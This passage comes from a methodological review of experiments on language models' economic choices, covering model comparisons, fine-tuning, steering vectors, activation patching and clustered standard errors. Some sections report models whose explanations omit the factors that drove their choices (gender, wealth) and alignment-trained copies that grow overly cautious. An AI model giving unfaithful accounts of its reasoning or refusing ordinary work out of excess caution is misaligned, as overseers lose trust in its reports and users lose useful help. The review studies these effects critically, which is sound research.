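where ρ is the share of the last value that carries over to the next and ε_t is random noise. The smaller models forecast as if ρ were higher than it was, as people do, while the larger models' forecasts for the next period were close to correct. But the larger models made the human error too when they forecast five periods ahead. In the other task, models decided how much to invest after seeing a stock's price chart. The larger models' investments depended more on visually striking movements, which also influence people.

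Bini and colleagues call these results descriptive and offer two conjectures about their causes. Training on human feedback may have taught the advanced models human preferences, and more data and computing power may have helped them find the statistically correct answer. The comparison can't test either conjecture because the models differ in all of these factors at once. Testing the first would require comparing checkpoints from before and after training on human feedback.

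The comparisons by size are also uneven. Llama 3 8B and 70B had similar architectures and training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a distilled version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to reproduce the larger model's behaviour. GPT-4o stands in for a smaller GPT-4, although OpenAI released it more than a year later and has not published the size of either. In the regressions, which pool all four pairs, larger models were significantly less rational on preferences, but the increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant.

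Bini and colleagues' results on preferences seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, who found that reasoning models came closest to the rational benchmark. But Bini and colleagues allow for risk aversion in their definition of rational choice, while Ge and colleagues consider only expected payoff. Bini and colleagues also tested models from before reasoning models became common, so "more advanced" meant something different in each study. This is a good reason not to treat a model's generation as a single factor with a single effect.

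### Does size explain the difference between Scout and Maverick?

In the Federal Reserve study, Cook and colleagues estimated that Llama 4 Maverick has almost no aversion to keeping more than half of the pot, while Llama 4 Scout, which they call a smaller version of Maverick, has a strong aversion. They take this as a sign that size can substantially influence preferences.

The two models probably do differ. The logarithms of their estimates differ by about 2.7, with a standard error of roughly 0.9, even though Scout's own estimate is very imprecise. It is much less clear that model size causes the difference.

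Llama 4 models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network has many specialized parts, called experts, and activates only some of them for each token. Maverick has 128 experts and about 400 billion parameters, while Scout has 16 experts and about 109 billion. Both activate about 17 billion parameters per token, so "size" here means the number of experts, not the computation per token. A clean test of the effect of size would also need the same data and training for both models, which the study does not establish.

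The difference also depends on the prompt. Scout offered far more than Maverick as a player, but both offered almost nothing as advisers. If size is the cause, it affects offers only in some roles.

Other models in the same study differ in their preferences even when they are the same size. Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 both have 24 billion parameters, but their estimated aversion to keeping more than half differs by about six standard errors on the logarithmic scale. Among Microsoft's three Phi 4 models, which all have 14 billion parameters, the ordinary version offered considerably more than the two reasoning versions when acting as an adviser, but not when acting as Player A.

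Cook and colleagues compare ten models that differ in scale, alignment, architecture and data. They write that this range allows them to isolate the impact of scale from the other factors, but it makes the effect of any one factor harder to isolate.

### What each comparison holds fixed

Comparisons between models are more informative when the models share more of their history. The table lists these comparisons from least to most controlled.

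| Comparison | Example | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Different makers | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Data, size, architecture and all training |
| Generations of one family | Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus | Data, architecture, training and often size |
| Sizes within one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Size, and any training choices that depend on it |
| Versions of similar size from one family | Qwen3 30B, conversational and reasoning | Several stages of training, and whether the model reasons before answering |
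| Adjacent checkpoints | Olmo 3 before and after training on preferred answers | One stage of training |

Even adjacent checkpoints differ in several ways, because each training stage has its own examples, method and length. If a model becomes more risk-averse after training on preferred answers, the cause could be the training method or the particular answers that raters preferred. But there are few enough possible causes to test.

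Many uncontrolled comparisons that agree can help identify a cause if the other differences between the models vary from one comparison to the next. If reasoning versions from ten developers all chose more consistently than their conversational counterparts, no single developer's data could explain the pattern. Three pairs from two developers are only initial evidence.

### Reasons that fit the choice

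Researchers who cannot compare checkpoints may hope to learn why a model made a choice from its own explanation. When Cook and colleagues asked models to explain their choices in the dictator game, their explanations mostly mentioned fairness and the academic literature. Phi 4 offered 40% of the pot and referred to game theory, where "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 offered little or nothing and cited rational self-interest, adding "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing".

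Both explanations would be reasonable in an ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so player A has to consider whether the offer is acceptable. In this dictator game, a refusal costs player A nothing, yet both models cited the prospect of acceptance to justify very different offers.

Both models may have confused the games, and this may have shaped their offers. They may instead have arrived at the offers in some other way and then produced a familiar justification. Many causes would lead to an offer near half, including a concern for fairness, a remembered experimental result, a tendency to please the user and a habit of answering "half" to questions about sharing. A model's explanation could mention one of these causes even if another produced the offer.

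An experiment can separate some of these causes. If Phi 4's offer depends on whether it is likely to be accepted, the offer should change when the prompt says that a refusal destroys the pot. If the offer depends on memorized studies of the game, it should change when the game is hard to recognize, but it hardly changed in the disguised version about yen. This is some evidence against memorization as the explanation, though the disguise changed other things too. Cook and colleagues say they do not try to separate the influence of knowledge from that of preferences.

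Asking for a reason can also change the choice, as it did for OLMo 2 in the yen game. In the gambling experiment by Ge and colleagues, most models came closer to the rational benchmark when they had to add one sentence of explanation. Their choices were often less rational when they had to give a mathematical explanation than when they had to give the single sentence. An explanation collected this way may therefore not apply to the choice the model would have made without the request.

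### Changing what the model names and what it omits

A counterfactual test checks a model's explanation of its choice by changing the prompt. The researcher varies a factor the model names and sees whether the choice changes, then does the same for a factor the model leaves out. An explanation is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that affect the choice.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, whose personal qualities also differed. It picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it picked the 26-year-old, now a man, in 30% of trials. Its explanations cited traits or skills more than 80% of the time and age more than 60% of the time, but never mentioned gender.

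To turn such tests into a score, the researchers measure the effect of each factor by how much the probabilities of the answers change. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_y q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and q(y) is its probability after the change. D is zero if nothing changes. For the nursing example, the observed shares give

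0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

They then record how often the explanations imply that the factor mattered, which is 0% for gender in this example. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the factors in a question, between each factor's effect and how often the explanations imply that it mattered. The score is 1 if the models mention factors in proportion to their effects, and negative if the models tend to mention the factors that matter least.

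Matton and colleagues tested 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o identified the factors in each question and wrote versions that each changed or removed one factor. The tested models answered each version 50 times, reasoning before each answer. The table shows the average scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
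|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models, but this ranking is uncertain because the intervals overlap heavily. There is stronger evidence that explanations are often incomplete. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had a smaller effect (0.07).

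A model can get a high score even when its explanations usually leave out an important factor. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The men's wealth had a considerable effect (0.28) on GPT-3.5's answers, but only 2% of its explanations mentioned it. GPT-3.5 still scored 0.72 because it always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an even larger effect.

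The same question shows that a cautious answer can have an unstated cause. GPT-4o almost always replied that it could not tell who was incompetent, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, though his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that discourages judgments about social groups. The test shows that mentioning wealth made the model more cautious, but tracing the caution to safety training would require comparing checkpoints from before and after that training.

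GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when rewriting questions for the test, and the method can fail when factors are correlated. If a model can guess a missing fact from the remaining text, removing that fact will seem to have no effect. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current reasoning models.

Models' explanations left out influential factors even when the models reasoned before answering. The written reasoning may well have influenced the answer, but so did parts of the prompt that it didn't mention. Explanations can also cite factors that had little influence, as when Mistral Small 3.1 used a persona to justify its offer.

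### Stated principles and actual choices

Researchers can ask a model for its general principles, rather than its reason for one choice, and compare them with what it does. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other subjects, each with several concrete scenarios. They estimated how often a model endorsed a principle by asking ten paraphrases of each general question, then measured how often it followed that principle in the scenarios.

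The average difference between the two rates was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4.1, the difference was largest for reciprocity (62 points) and smallest for fairness (20 points). The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of this comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

These averages combine the effects of several factors, because a general question and a scenario differ in length, wording, answer format and sometimes in what the model has to answer. For example, GPT-4.1 said yes when asked whether employees should be paid according to their contribution. In the scenario, it had to guess why someone who contributes 5% less than others insists on an equal bonus. It chose self-interest when the person was a colleague and the difficulty of measuring performance when the person was "you". Neither answer contradicts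 the principle about pay, although the difference between them looks like a self-serving double standard.

Comparing the scenarios with each other gives better causal evidence, because Gu and colleagues tried to change one feature at a time. In one pair, an autonomous car can avoid five pedestrians by swerving into other people. GPT-4.1 chose to swerve when this would hit one person but not when it would hit two. Only the number of people in the car's new path changed, so that number caused the switch, at least in the reported answers.

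Another pair of choices comes close to testing whether the model's explanations are faithful. When GPT-4.1 played Peter, it preferred a very attractive woman who earned $70,000 to an average-looking woman who earned $90,000. When it played Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it preferred the average-looking man with the higher income. It justified the second choice by citing compatibility and long-term stability, and did not mention gender.

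Gu and colleagues conclude that the gender of the person choosing was entirely responsible. However, the second version also changed both candidates' names and genders, so the model may have been reacting to an attractive man with a modest income, regardless of who was choosing. Having Kate choose between the two women, and Peter between the two men, would separate these possibilities. Either way, the model's explanation is incomplete because it omits gender, the only substantial difference between the prompts.

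They also interpret GPT-4.1's higher average Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.70, compared with 0.42 for Gemini) as a sign of deeper changes in its internal reasoning. This doesn't follow, because they calculate both measures from the same answers, and the divergence contains no information about what happened inside the model. It gives more weight to changes that start from a very low probability. For example, a rise from 50% to 90% and a rise from 5% to 45% are both changes of 40 points, but the divergence is 0.37 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

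### Irrelevant images and investment advice

A model's stated belief can be accurate and still fail to explain its choice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3, and the stock either paid $10 or lost $10. A "good" stock paid $10 with 75% probability, and a "bad" one with 25% probability. Each model completed 100 series of six choices, with the same type of stock throughout each series.

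Before each choice, the model saw a randomly selected image and described the memories that it brought to mind. The instructions said that the image had nothing to do with the investment. After the choice, the model learned what the stock had paid and estimated the probability that it was good. If the stock paid $10 in k of the first n rounds, the correct probability is

1 / (1 + 3^(n−2k)).

If a model assigns probability p to the stock being good, the stock's expected payoff under that estimate is 10p − 5 dollars. This exceeds the bond's $3 only if p is above 0.8. After one gain and no losses, the correct probability is 75%, so a model that maximizes its expected payoff should still buy the bond. After two gains and no losses, it is 90%, so the model should buy the stock.

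The models' probability estimates were close to correct and hardly varied with the images, but their choices did. Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by how positive human volunteers found them, and each step up raised the chance of buying the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The headline figure of 16.8 points is ten times this, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, so they differ by about 15 points. Even images of sports had an effect.

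Because the images were random, this is good evidence that they influenced the choices. The contrast with beliefs is harder to interpret, because the models chose soon after seeing the image but gave their probability estimates later, after learning the stock's latest payoff. When Zheng moved the probability question to just after the image, the estimates also shifted slightly in the direction of the image. The effect on choices was still much larger, but some of the original contrast probably came from the order of the questions.

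The images also do not explain why the models' choices disagreed with their beliefs. The models bought the stock far more often than their own estimates justified, and a large discrepancy remained both when there were no images and when the prompt told the models to use only their stated probability. Risk aversion can't account for this, since it would make them buy the stock less often. The models also didn't need to buy the stock to learn about it, because they saw its payoff whether or not they bought it.

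Zheng suggests that a positive image leads a model to recall positive events, which then make the stock more attractive. Once the analysis controls for the tone of the recalled memories, the image no longer has a significant effect. This analysis is more convincing than Bini and colleagues' similar analysis of confidence, because the memories came before the choice. But the model wrote the memories itself, so whatever made a memory positive may also have made the stock more appealing. Inserting randomly chosen memories would be a better test.

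The images had less influence on the GPT-5 models than on the older ones, which Zheng links to stronger reasoning. The GPT-5 models also differ from the older ones in data and training, so reasoning is only one possible cause. Showing the same images to one model at several reasoning settings would directly test whether reasoning reduces their influence.

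## Experiments that alter the model itself

A model is a file of numbers, so researchers can copy it, change the copy and give both versions the same prompts. They can then observe both the altered copy's choice, Y(1), and the original's, Y(0), which is rarely possible when they compare two different models. Both versions have the same size, architecture and earlier training, so these factors can't explain a difference between their choices.

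Researchers alter a model in two main ways. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training and uses for every prompt. Steering changes the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular prompt, and leaves the weights unchanged.

Either alteration can be a compound treatment. A few hundred training examples teach a model a topic, a tone and a typical answer length along with the intended preference, and any of these could affect its choices.

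### Training a model toward a chosen attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose between portfolios according to a risk-aversion parameter β they set in advance. The target was 0.0001 for one copy, which is close to indifference to risk, and 0.0045 for the other. The original model's β was 0.0091, so both copies learned to take more risk. Buchanan and Foster describe the second target as more risk averse, which is true only relative to the first.

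Buchanan and Foster also used their formula for estimating β in reverse, putting in a target β* and a value for κ, the strength of the response, to get the log odds that the model should assign to the two portfolios. In the earlier example, where portfolio A offers a 5% return with a 10% deviation and B offers 12% with 30%, B is worth 7 − 919β* more than A. This is 6.9 for the first target and 2.9 for the second. With a κ of 1, the first copy should choose B 99.9% of the time.

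For each training pair, the software compares the model's actual gap between the scores for A and B with the target gap. In the simplest form, training minimizes the average squared difference between the two:

L = (1/M) Σ_m (actual gap_m − target gap_m)².

If the model favours A too strongly, training changes the weights to shrink the gap. The prompt never mentions the target preference, so the model cannot be following an instruction.

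Buchanan and Foster then estimated β from portfolio pairs they had not used in training. The last column of the table applies their estimates to the example at temperature 1.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated β | Estimated κ | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 49% |
| Target of 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| Target of 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.72 | 88% |

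The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but they are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates, based on the standard errors it reports. These misses are too small to matter in practice, since the larger one changes the relative value of the two portfolios by less than 0.1 percentage points of return. The result also supports the estimation method, which recovered a β that the researchers had built into the model.

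Training also raised κ, about 26-fold in one copy and 18-fold in the other. With the new β and the old κ, the copies would choose B only 57% and 53% of the time. With the old β and a κ of 1, the model would choose B 20% of the time. The copies' choices therefore reflect both a new attitude to risk and a much stronger response to value. For the first target, Buchanan and Foster raised κ on purpose, because rounding errors would otherwise have obscured the small gaps between scores.

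Both copies also became better at treating identical portfolios alike, but the full training objective directly penalized any preference between them. Other properties got worse. In the copy with the 0.0045 target, the score for ignoring an inferior third option fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios produced circular preferences. An earlier version of this copy, trained with a simpler objective, matched the target β equally well but scored only 0.59 for ignoring the third option, so matching β does not determine a model's other behavior.

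The test used new pairs from the same task, and Buchanan and Foster checked alternative wordings only on the original models. This gap is important because a more compact prompt had already lowered the original Llama's β to 0.0002, nearly as far as fine-tuning did, so a change in wording might also undo the effect of fine-tuning.

### Does alignment training make models cautious?

Developers fine-tune their models to be harmless, helpful and honest, which is often called alignment. This training might also change how a model invests, though that isn't its purpose. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) first looked for signs of this in 30 existing models. The models that more often refused to state their attitude to risk also invested less in a risky asset. Frequent refusals may be a sign of heavier alignment, but the models differ in many other ways that could also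 explain the lower investment.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on one model, Mistral 7B. For each of the three principles, they used a public set of about 60 questions, and each question had an aligned and a misaligned answer. For example, one question asks how to make a bomb, and the aligned answer declines to help. They set aside a quarter of the questions for validation, then trained one copy of the model on each principle and a fourth copy on all three.

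The original model mostly described itself as risk neutral, but the copy trained on all three principles described itself as risk averse in 98% of its answers. This copy also invested significantly less than the original when the sums were large. The aligned copies put less money into a stock-market fund and more into US Treasury notes, and telling them to be risk-loving did not easily reverse this shift.

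The models also read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored how much each company was likely to invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original, 0.050 for the copy trained to be harmless and 0.001 for the copy trained on all three principles. Scores from the single-principle copies predicted later capital spending better than the original's did, but scores from the copy trained on all three did not predict it significantly. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that some alignment helps but too much makes a model overly cautious.

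The combined copy had about three times as many training examples as each of the others, so the amount of training may matter more than the combination of principles. A model that gives nearly the same answer to every transcript could also have an average score near zero and no predictive power, which would indicate a loss of ability rather than excessive caution.

One of the investment questions is also a poor measure of how cautious a model is. The model has $10 and can put any part of it into an asset that either doubles the money or loses it all, with equal probability. The expected gain is zero, so even a slightly risk-averse investor should invest nothing. A low investment is therefore not a mistake, and it doesn't show whether the model is mildly or extremely cautious.

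### Why training needs a placebo

All three single-principle copies gave lower investment scores than the original, although they were fine-tuned on different material. Perhaps all three principles encourage caution, or perhaps fine-tuning on any small set of polite, assistant-style answers would have lowered the scores. Ouyang and colleagues cannot rule out either explanation, because they compare the aligned copies only with each other and with the original.

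A placebo would help separate them. The researchers would train another copy on neutral material, such as questions about cooking, with the same number and length of examples and the same settings. The total effect then has two parts:

Y(aligned) − Y(original) = [Y(aligned) − Y(placebo)] + [Y(placebo) − Y(original)].

The first bracket is the effect of the aligned content, and the second is the effect of being fine-tuned at all. If the original gave risk-averse answers 30% of the time, the placebo copy 50% and the aligned copy 98%, the content would account for 48 of the 68 points. (The 30% and 50% are invented.)

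The alignment data would allow an even closer placebo. For each question, the researchers could toss a coin to decide whether to train the copy on the aligned or the misaligned answer. This copy would see the same questions in the same format, but the answers would not consistently teach it to be harmless, helpful or honest.

A suitable placebo for Buchanan and Foster's experiment would be a copy trained toward the original β of 0.0091, with the same κ and the same objective as the others. Their two copies are not good controls for each other, because the near-neutral one was trained on more examples, for five passes instead of two, and toward a different κ.

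Fine-tuning also involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. Asking one trained copy thousands of questions gives a precise estimate for that copy, but measuring how much the result varies between copies requires several training runs.

### Training on solutions to economic games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) built a better comparison into their design by fine-tuning GPT-4o into two agents with the same method. They trained the self-interested agent to maximize its own payoff and the moral agent to balance its payoff against a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

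The training data came from games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Lu and colleagues calculated the best strategy under each set of preferences and trained the agents on these strategies and the reasoning behind them. Both agents were trained on economic games, so that training alone cannot explain a difference between them.

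They then tested the agents as two firms that repeatedly set prices. The benchmark was the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone.

| Agent | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the Nash price |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the Nash price | At the Nash price |
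| Moral | Above the Nash price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the Nash price |

The original model's prices varied most between prompts, and the moral agent's varied least. Training altered how much the prompt mattered, which is an interaction between a model factor and a prompt factor.

The moral agent's low prices are surprising because two firms that charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price. An agent that based its price on what would happen if both firms acted alike, and counted only the firms' profits, should therefore charge more than the Nash price. The moral agent may have taken customers into account, or it may have learned a general idea of moral behaviour from the written reasoning. The training clearly carried over to a new task, but the agent may not have learned the intended formula. Training another copy on the strategies without the reasoning would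 help show what the agent learned.

The agents also answered questions about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either passengers or pedestrians. Both agreed that a car should save the larger number of people. As expected from its training, the self-interested agent became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, while the moral agent's answers stayed the same. The original GPT-4o consistently put others ahead of itself.

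### How to build a control vector

Fine-tuning changes a model for every prompt, and it is hard to see what has changed inside. Researchers can make a more targeted change with a control vector, which is a direction they add to the model's activations to push its output toward some behaviour. They can strengthen the vector, reverse it or switch it off.

An LLM processes text in a series of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Cook and colleagues built their control vector from pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words. In one pair, the system message was either "You are a rationally optimizing agent" or "You are a fair and equitable agent". The rest of the prompt was the same story, a disguised dictator game in which a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount.

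The next step is to run both prompts and subtract the fair prompt's activations from the rational prompt's. If a layer had only two activations, with values of (3, 1) for the rational prompt and (1, 2) for the fair one, the difference would be (2, −1). The difference from any single pair also reflects that pair's wording, so Cook and colleagues averaged over many pairs, using different synonyms and putting the key phrase in the system message in some pairs and the user's message in others. If a second pair gave a difference of (2, −2), the average would be (2, −1.5).

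Finally, the researcher runs a new prompt and adds this vector to the activations, multiplied by a coefficient s:

g′_k = f_k(g_{k−1} + sΔ).

Here g_{k−1} is the output of the previous layer, Δ is the control vector and f_k is layer k's computation. If the activation is (2, 2) and s is 0.5, the layer receives (3, 1.25). A negative s pushes the activation in the opposite direction, toward fairness.

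Researchers can add the vector at every layer or only at some. Each addition affects every later layer, so adding the vector at many layers can disturb the model far more than adding it once. Cook and colleagues do not name the layers they used.

### Steering offers and job searches

Cook and colleagues applied the vector to Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They tested a range of coefficients and collected about 100 answers at each. In the first-person dictator game, positive coefficients tended to move offers toward zero and negative ones toward half the pot. Even Gemma 3, which normally offered nothing, made more equal offers at extreme settings.

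The vector came from the currency story but also worked in the ordinary dictator game, so it did not depend on that story's details. Its effect in the currency game was generally small. Cook and colleagues suggest this is because the story already led models to offer very little.

They report distributions of offers but no average effect for each coefficient, which makes the vector hard to compare with other treatments. They wanted more precise control than disguised prompts had given them, but when they removed the randomness from the models' answers, much of the change tended to occur around a coefficient of zero, where the vector reverses direction. Choosing a coefficient may therefore not reliably produce a particular offer between zero and half.

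Steering was less consistent in the job-search task. Waiting for a better wage takes patience but is also risky, so Cook and colleagues built one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance. With the risk vector, they moved Phi 4's estimated discount factor across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but Gemma 3 did not respond at any coefficient.

They found no material difference in effectiveness between the patience and risk vectors. Each vector is named for the prompts that produced it, and the two sets of prompts may have captured much the same thing, such as a general willingness to hold out. The risk vector's success is therefore not evidence that Phi 4 treats the job search as a problem of risk.

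Gemma 3's lack of response is also ambiguous. Cook and colleagues suggest that some preferences may be spread too widely through a model for one vector to capture. Their prompts may also have produced a poor vector for this model.

### Does the model normally use that direction?

If adding a vector to a model's activations changes its offers, then activations in that direction can influence the choice, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so without the intervention.

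Another weakness of the dictator-game vector is that it was derived from prompts that told the model to be rational or fair. Adding it may therefore have much the same effect as putting the instruction back into the prompt. The experiments with preference statements showed that models readily follow such instructions, so the vector's effect may not help explain why a model shares money when it has no instruction.

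One way to test normal use is to remove the direction. Let d be the control vector scaled to a length of 1, and h an activation during an ordinary prompt. The part of h that lies along d is (h · d)d, and subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (h · d)d.

In the two-number example, d is (0.8, −0.6). The activation (2, 2) has a component of 0.4 along d, and removing it leaves (1.68, 2.24). If Phi 4 normally offers half the pot because of this component, removing it should change the offer. If the offer stays the same, the direction is probably not necessary, although the model may be able to reach the same answer another way.

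Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the model produced for another prompt. Suppose an open-weight model chooses an equal split 95% of the time when told to care about fairness and 5% of the time when told to care about the total payoff. The researcher saves the activation at one layer during the fairness prompt and inserts it at the same layer during the total-payoff prompt. If equal splits rise from 5% to 70%, the patch has transferred

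(70 − 5) / (95 − 5) ≈ 72%

of the difference between the prompts. (These numbers are invented.) A patch just before the answer may simply carry over a finished decision, so patches at earlier layers are more informative. Replacing only the component along d would test whether that direction carries the difference. Patching two prompts without any preference statement, such as the adviser and player versions of the dictator game, would say more about the model's own tendencies.

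Cook and colleagues report no removal or patching tests. Their experiment is evidence that activations can be used to steer offers, but not that they found the preference that normally produces those offers.

### Random directions and damaged models

Any large change to a model's activations may affect its answers. Researchers can check for this by adding random vectors of the same length at the same layers. If the fairness vector moves offers by 30 percentage points and 100 random vectors rarely move them by more than 5, the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its length.

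Comparison with a random direction is a fairly easy test to pass, because most random directions probably have little to do with anything the model represents. A stricter control would use the same pairs of prompts but reverse the order of subtraction in a randomly chosen half of them. The fairness contrast would then largely cancel out while other features of the prompts remained. Researchers would need to rescale the resulting vector to the length of the original one. They could also build a vector from an unrelated contrast, such as formal and informal language.

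Strong steering can damage a model's general ability, and the damage may look like a preference. Zero and one half are both common answers to questions about dividing money, so a model that could no longer interpret the game correctly might give either. This is a particular concern for Gemma 3, which moved toward equal offers only at extreme settings.

The pie game would be a useful check here too, because a vector that changes only the concern for fairness should not change the even division. If the steered model starts to divide the pot unevenly, the vector has probably affected its understanding of the game. Researchers could also test the model's arithmetic, its choices when one option is better in every way, and how often it answers in the requested format.

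Fine-tuned models need similar checks. Lu and colleagues tested theirs on standard benchmarks for bias, false statements, unnecessary refusals and resistance to harmful requests. These tests can reveal side effects outside economics, but not whether a model has become worse at calculating payoffs.

### Why most of this work uses open-weight models

Researchers need to run a model on hardware they control to add, remove or patch its activations. The developers of closed models such as GPT-4o usually provide only the text of an answer, sometimes with the probabilities of a few words. Cook and colleagues left out closed models for this reason and because other researchers could not reliably repeat experiments on them.

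Researchers can sometimes fine-tune a closed model, as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but the developer controls the training process and the researchers cannot inspect what changed. Buchanan and Foster needed an open-weight model because their method requires a custom objective based on the model's internal scores.

Closed models have usually had extensive alignment training before researchers can use them. Ouyang and colleagues chose Mistral partly because it had less, which left more room for their own training to have an effect. These experiments also need the original model to remain available, and a developer can withdraw or update a closed model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the same version.

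Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models. The open-weight models altered in these studies have 7 to 27 billion parameters, and they may respond differently to training or steering than the much larger systems that companies use as agents.

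## How far an estimated effect can be trusted

An experiment with 200 human participants is limited by the uncertainty of a sample that size, but a researcher can send a language model the same prompt a hundred thousand times and make the margin of error on a single comparison as small as the budget allows. Whether the smaller margin makes the conclusion more reliable depends on what the conclusion is about.

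### What counts as an observation

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single answer, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates. Depending on the study, the experimental unit may be a prompt template, a conversation or a whole model. Treating 1,000 answers to one prompt as if they came from 1,000 participants is called pseudoreplication. All the answers share the quirks of that prompt, so collecting more of them does not average those quirks out.

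Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this in tests of model ability. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(V_between + V_within / K) / n.

V_between measures how much the questions differ from each other, and V_within measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary, on average. Raising K, the number of calls per question, shrinks only the V_within term. In Miller's example, where answers are right or wrong and difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The formula also applies to treatment effects, with templates in place of questions and the difference between two conditions in place of the score.

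Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all the randomness between calls, but it doesn't make the average more precise, because it also increases the differences between questions. A question that the model got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it got right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, this triples V_between, and the average is no more precise than with one call per question at temperature 1. If the developer provides the probabilities of the answers, using them directly removes V_within without increasing V_between.

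### Two intervals from one experiment

In an invented example, a researcher writes ten templates about dividing money and tests each one with and without the sentence "You only care about fairness between players", using 100 calls per condition. The sentence raises the share of equal splits by an average of 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, but the standard deviation of the effect across templates is 25 points.

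If the researcher treats all 1,000 calls in each condition as independent, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 16 to 24 points. If the templates are the unit, there are only ten observations, and the standard error is 25/√10, or 7.9 points. With so few observations the multiplier is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives an interval of about 2 to 38 points.

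The narrow interval is right for a company that uses exactly these ten templates in its product and wants to know the sentence's effect in them, but anyone who wants to know the effect in prompts of this kind generally, including ones not yet written, needs the wide interval.

As a general rule, *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) recommends adjusting for clusters if researchers sampled the clusters from a larger population or assigned the treatment to whole clusters. Researchers can't tell from the data alone whether to adjust. In one of the paper's simulations, the effect differs sharply between clusters, yet the adjusted standard errors are far too large because the sample already includes every cluster in the population.

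In the example, each template appears in both conditions, so only the sampling reason can apply. If the researcher had put the sentence in five templates and left it out of the other five, the assignment reason would also apply. The difference between the two groups could then come from the templates themselves, and the narrow interval would be wrong even for the company.

The wide interval may still be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the ten templates were a random sample of possible wordings. One person or one model usually writes them all, as when GPT-4 reworded the price-gouging question. Ten versions from one source probably differ less than prompts from ten users.

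More templates help much more than more calls. The table shows the interval under different designs, using templates as the unit.

| Templates | Calls per condition in each | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2 to 38 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | 3 to 37 points |
| 40 | 25 | 11 to 29 points |
| 100 | 10 | 14 to 26 points |

Apart from the second row, every design uses 1,000 calls per condition.

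The choice of clustering unit has mattered in published work. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage tripled the standard error. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), on illusions about time, has 6,684 pairs of scenarios but only 115 templates, so it clusters its standard errors by template. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political answers, paired each of up to 2,700 fictional biographies with up to 116 survey questions. After clustering by question and biography, the large effect of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. In a separate analysis, the large effects of framing also remained significant after clustering by topic. The near-total effects of preference statements in dictator games are therefore fairly unlikely to lose significance after clustering, while effects of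 three or four points, such as those of the rational-investor role, are much more likely to.

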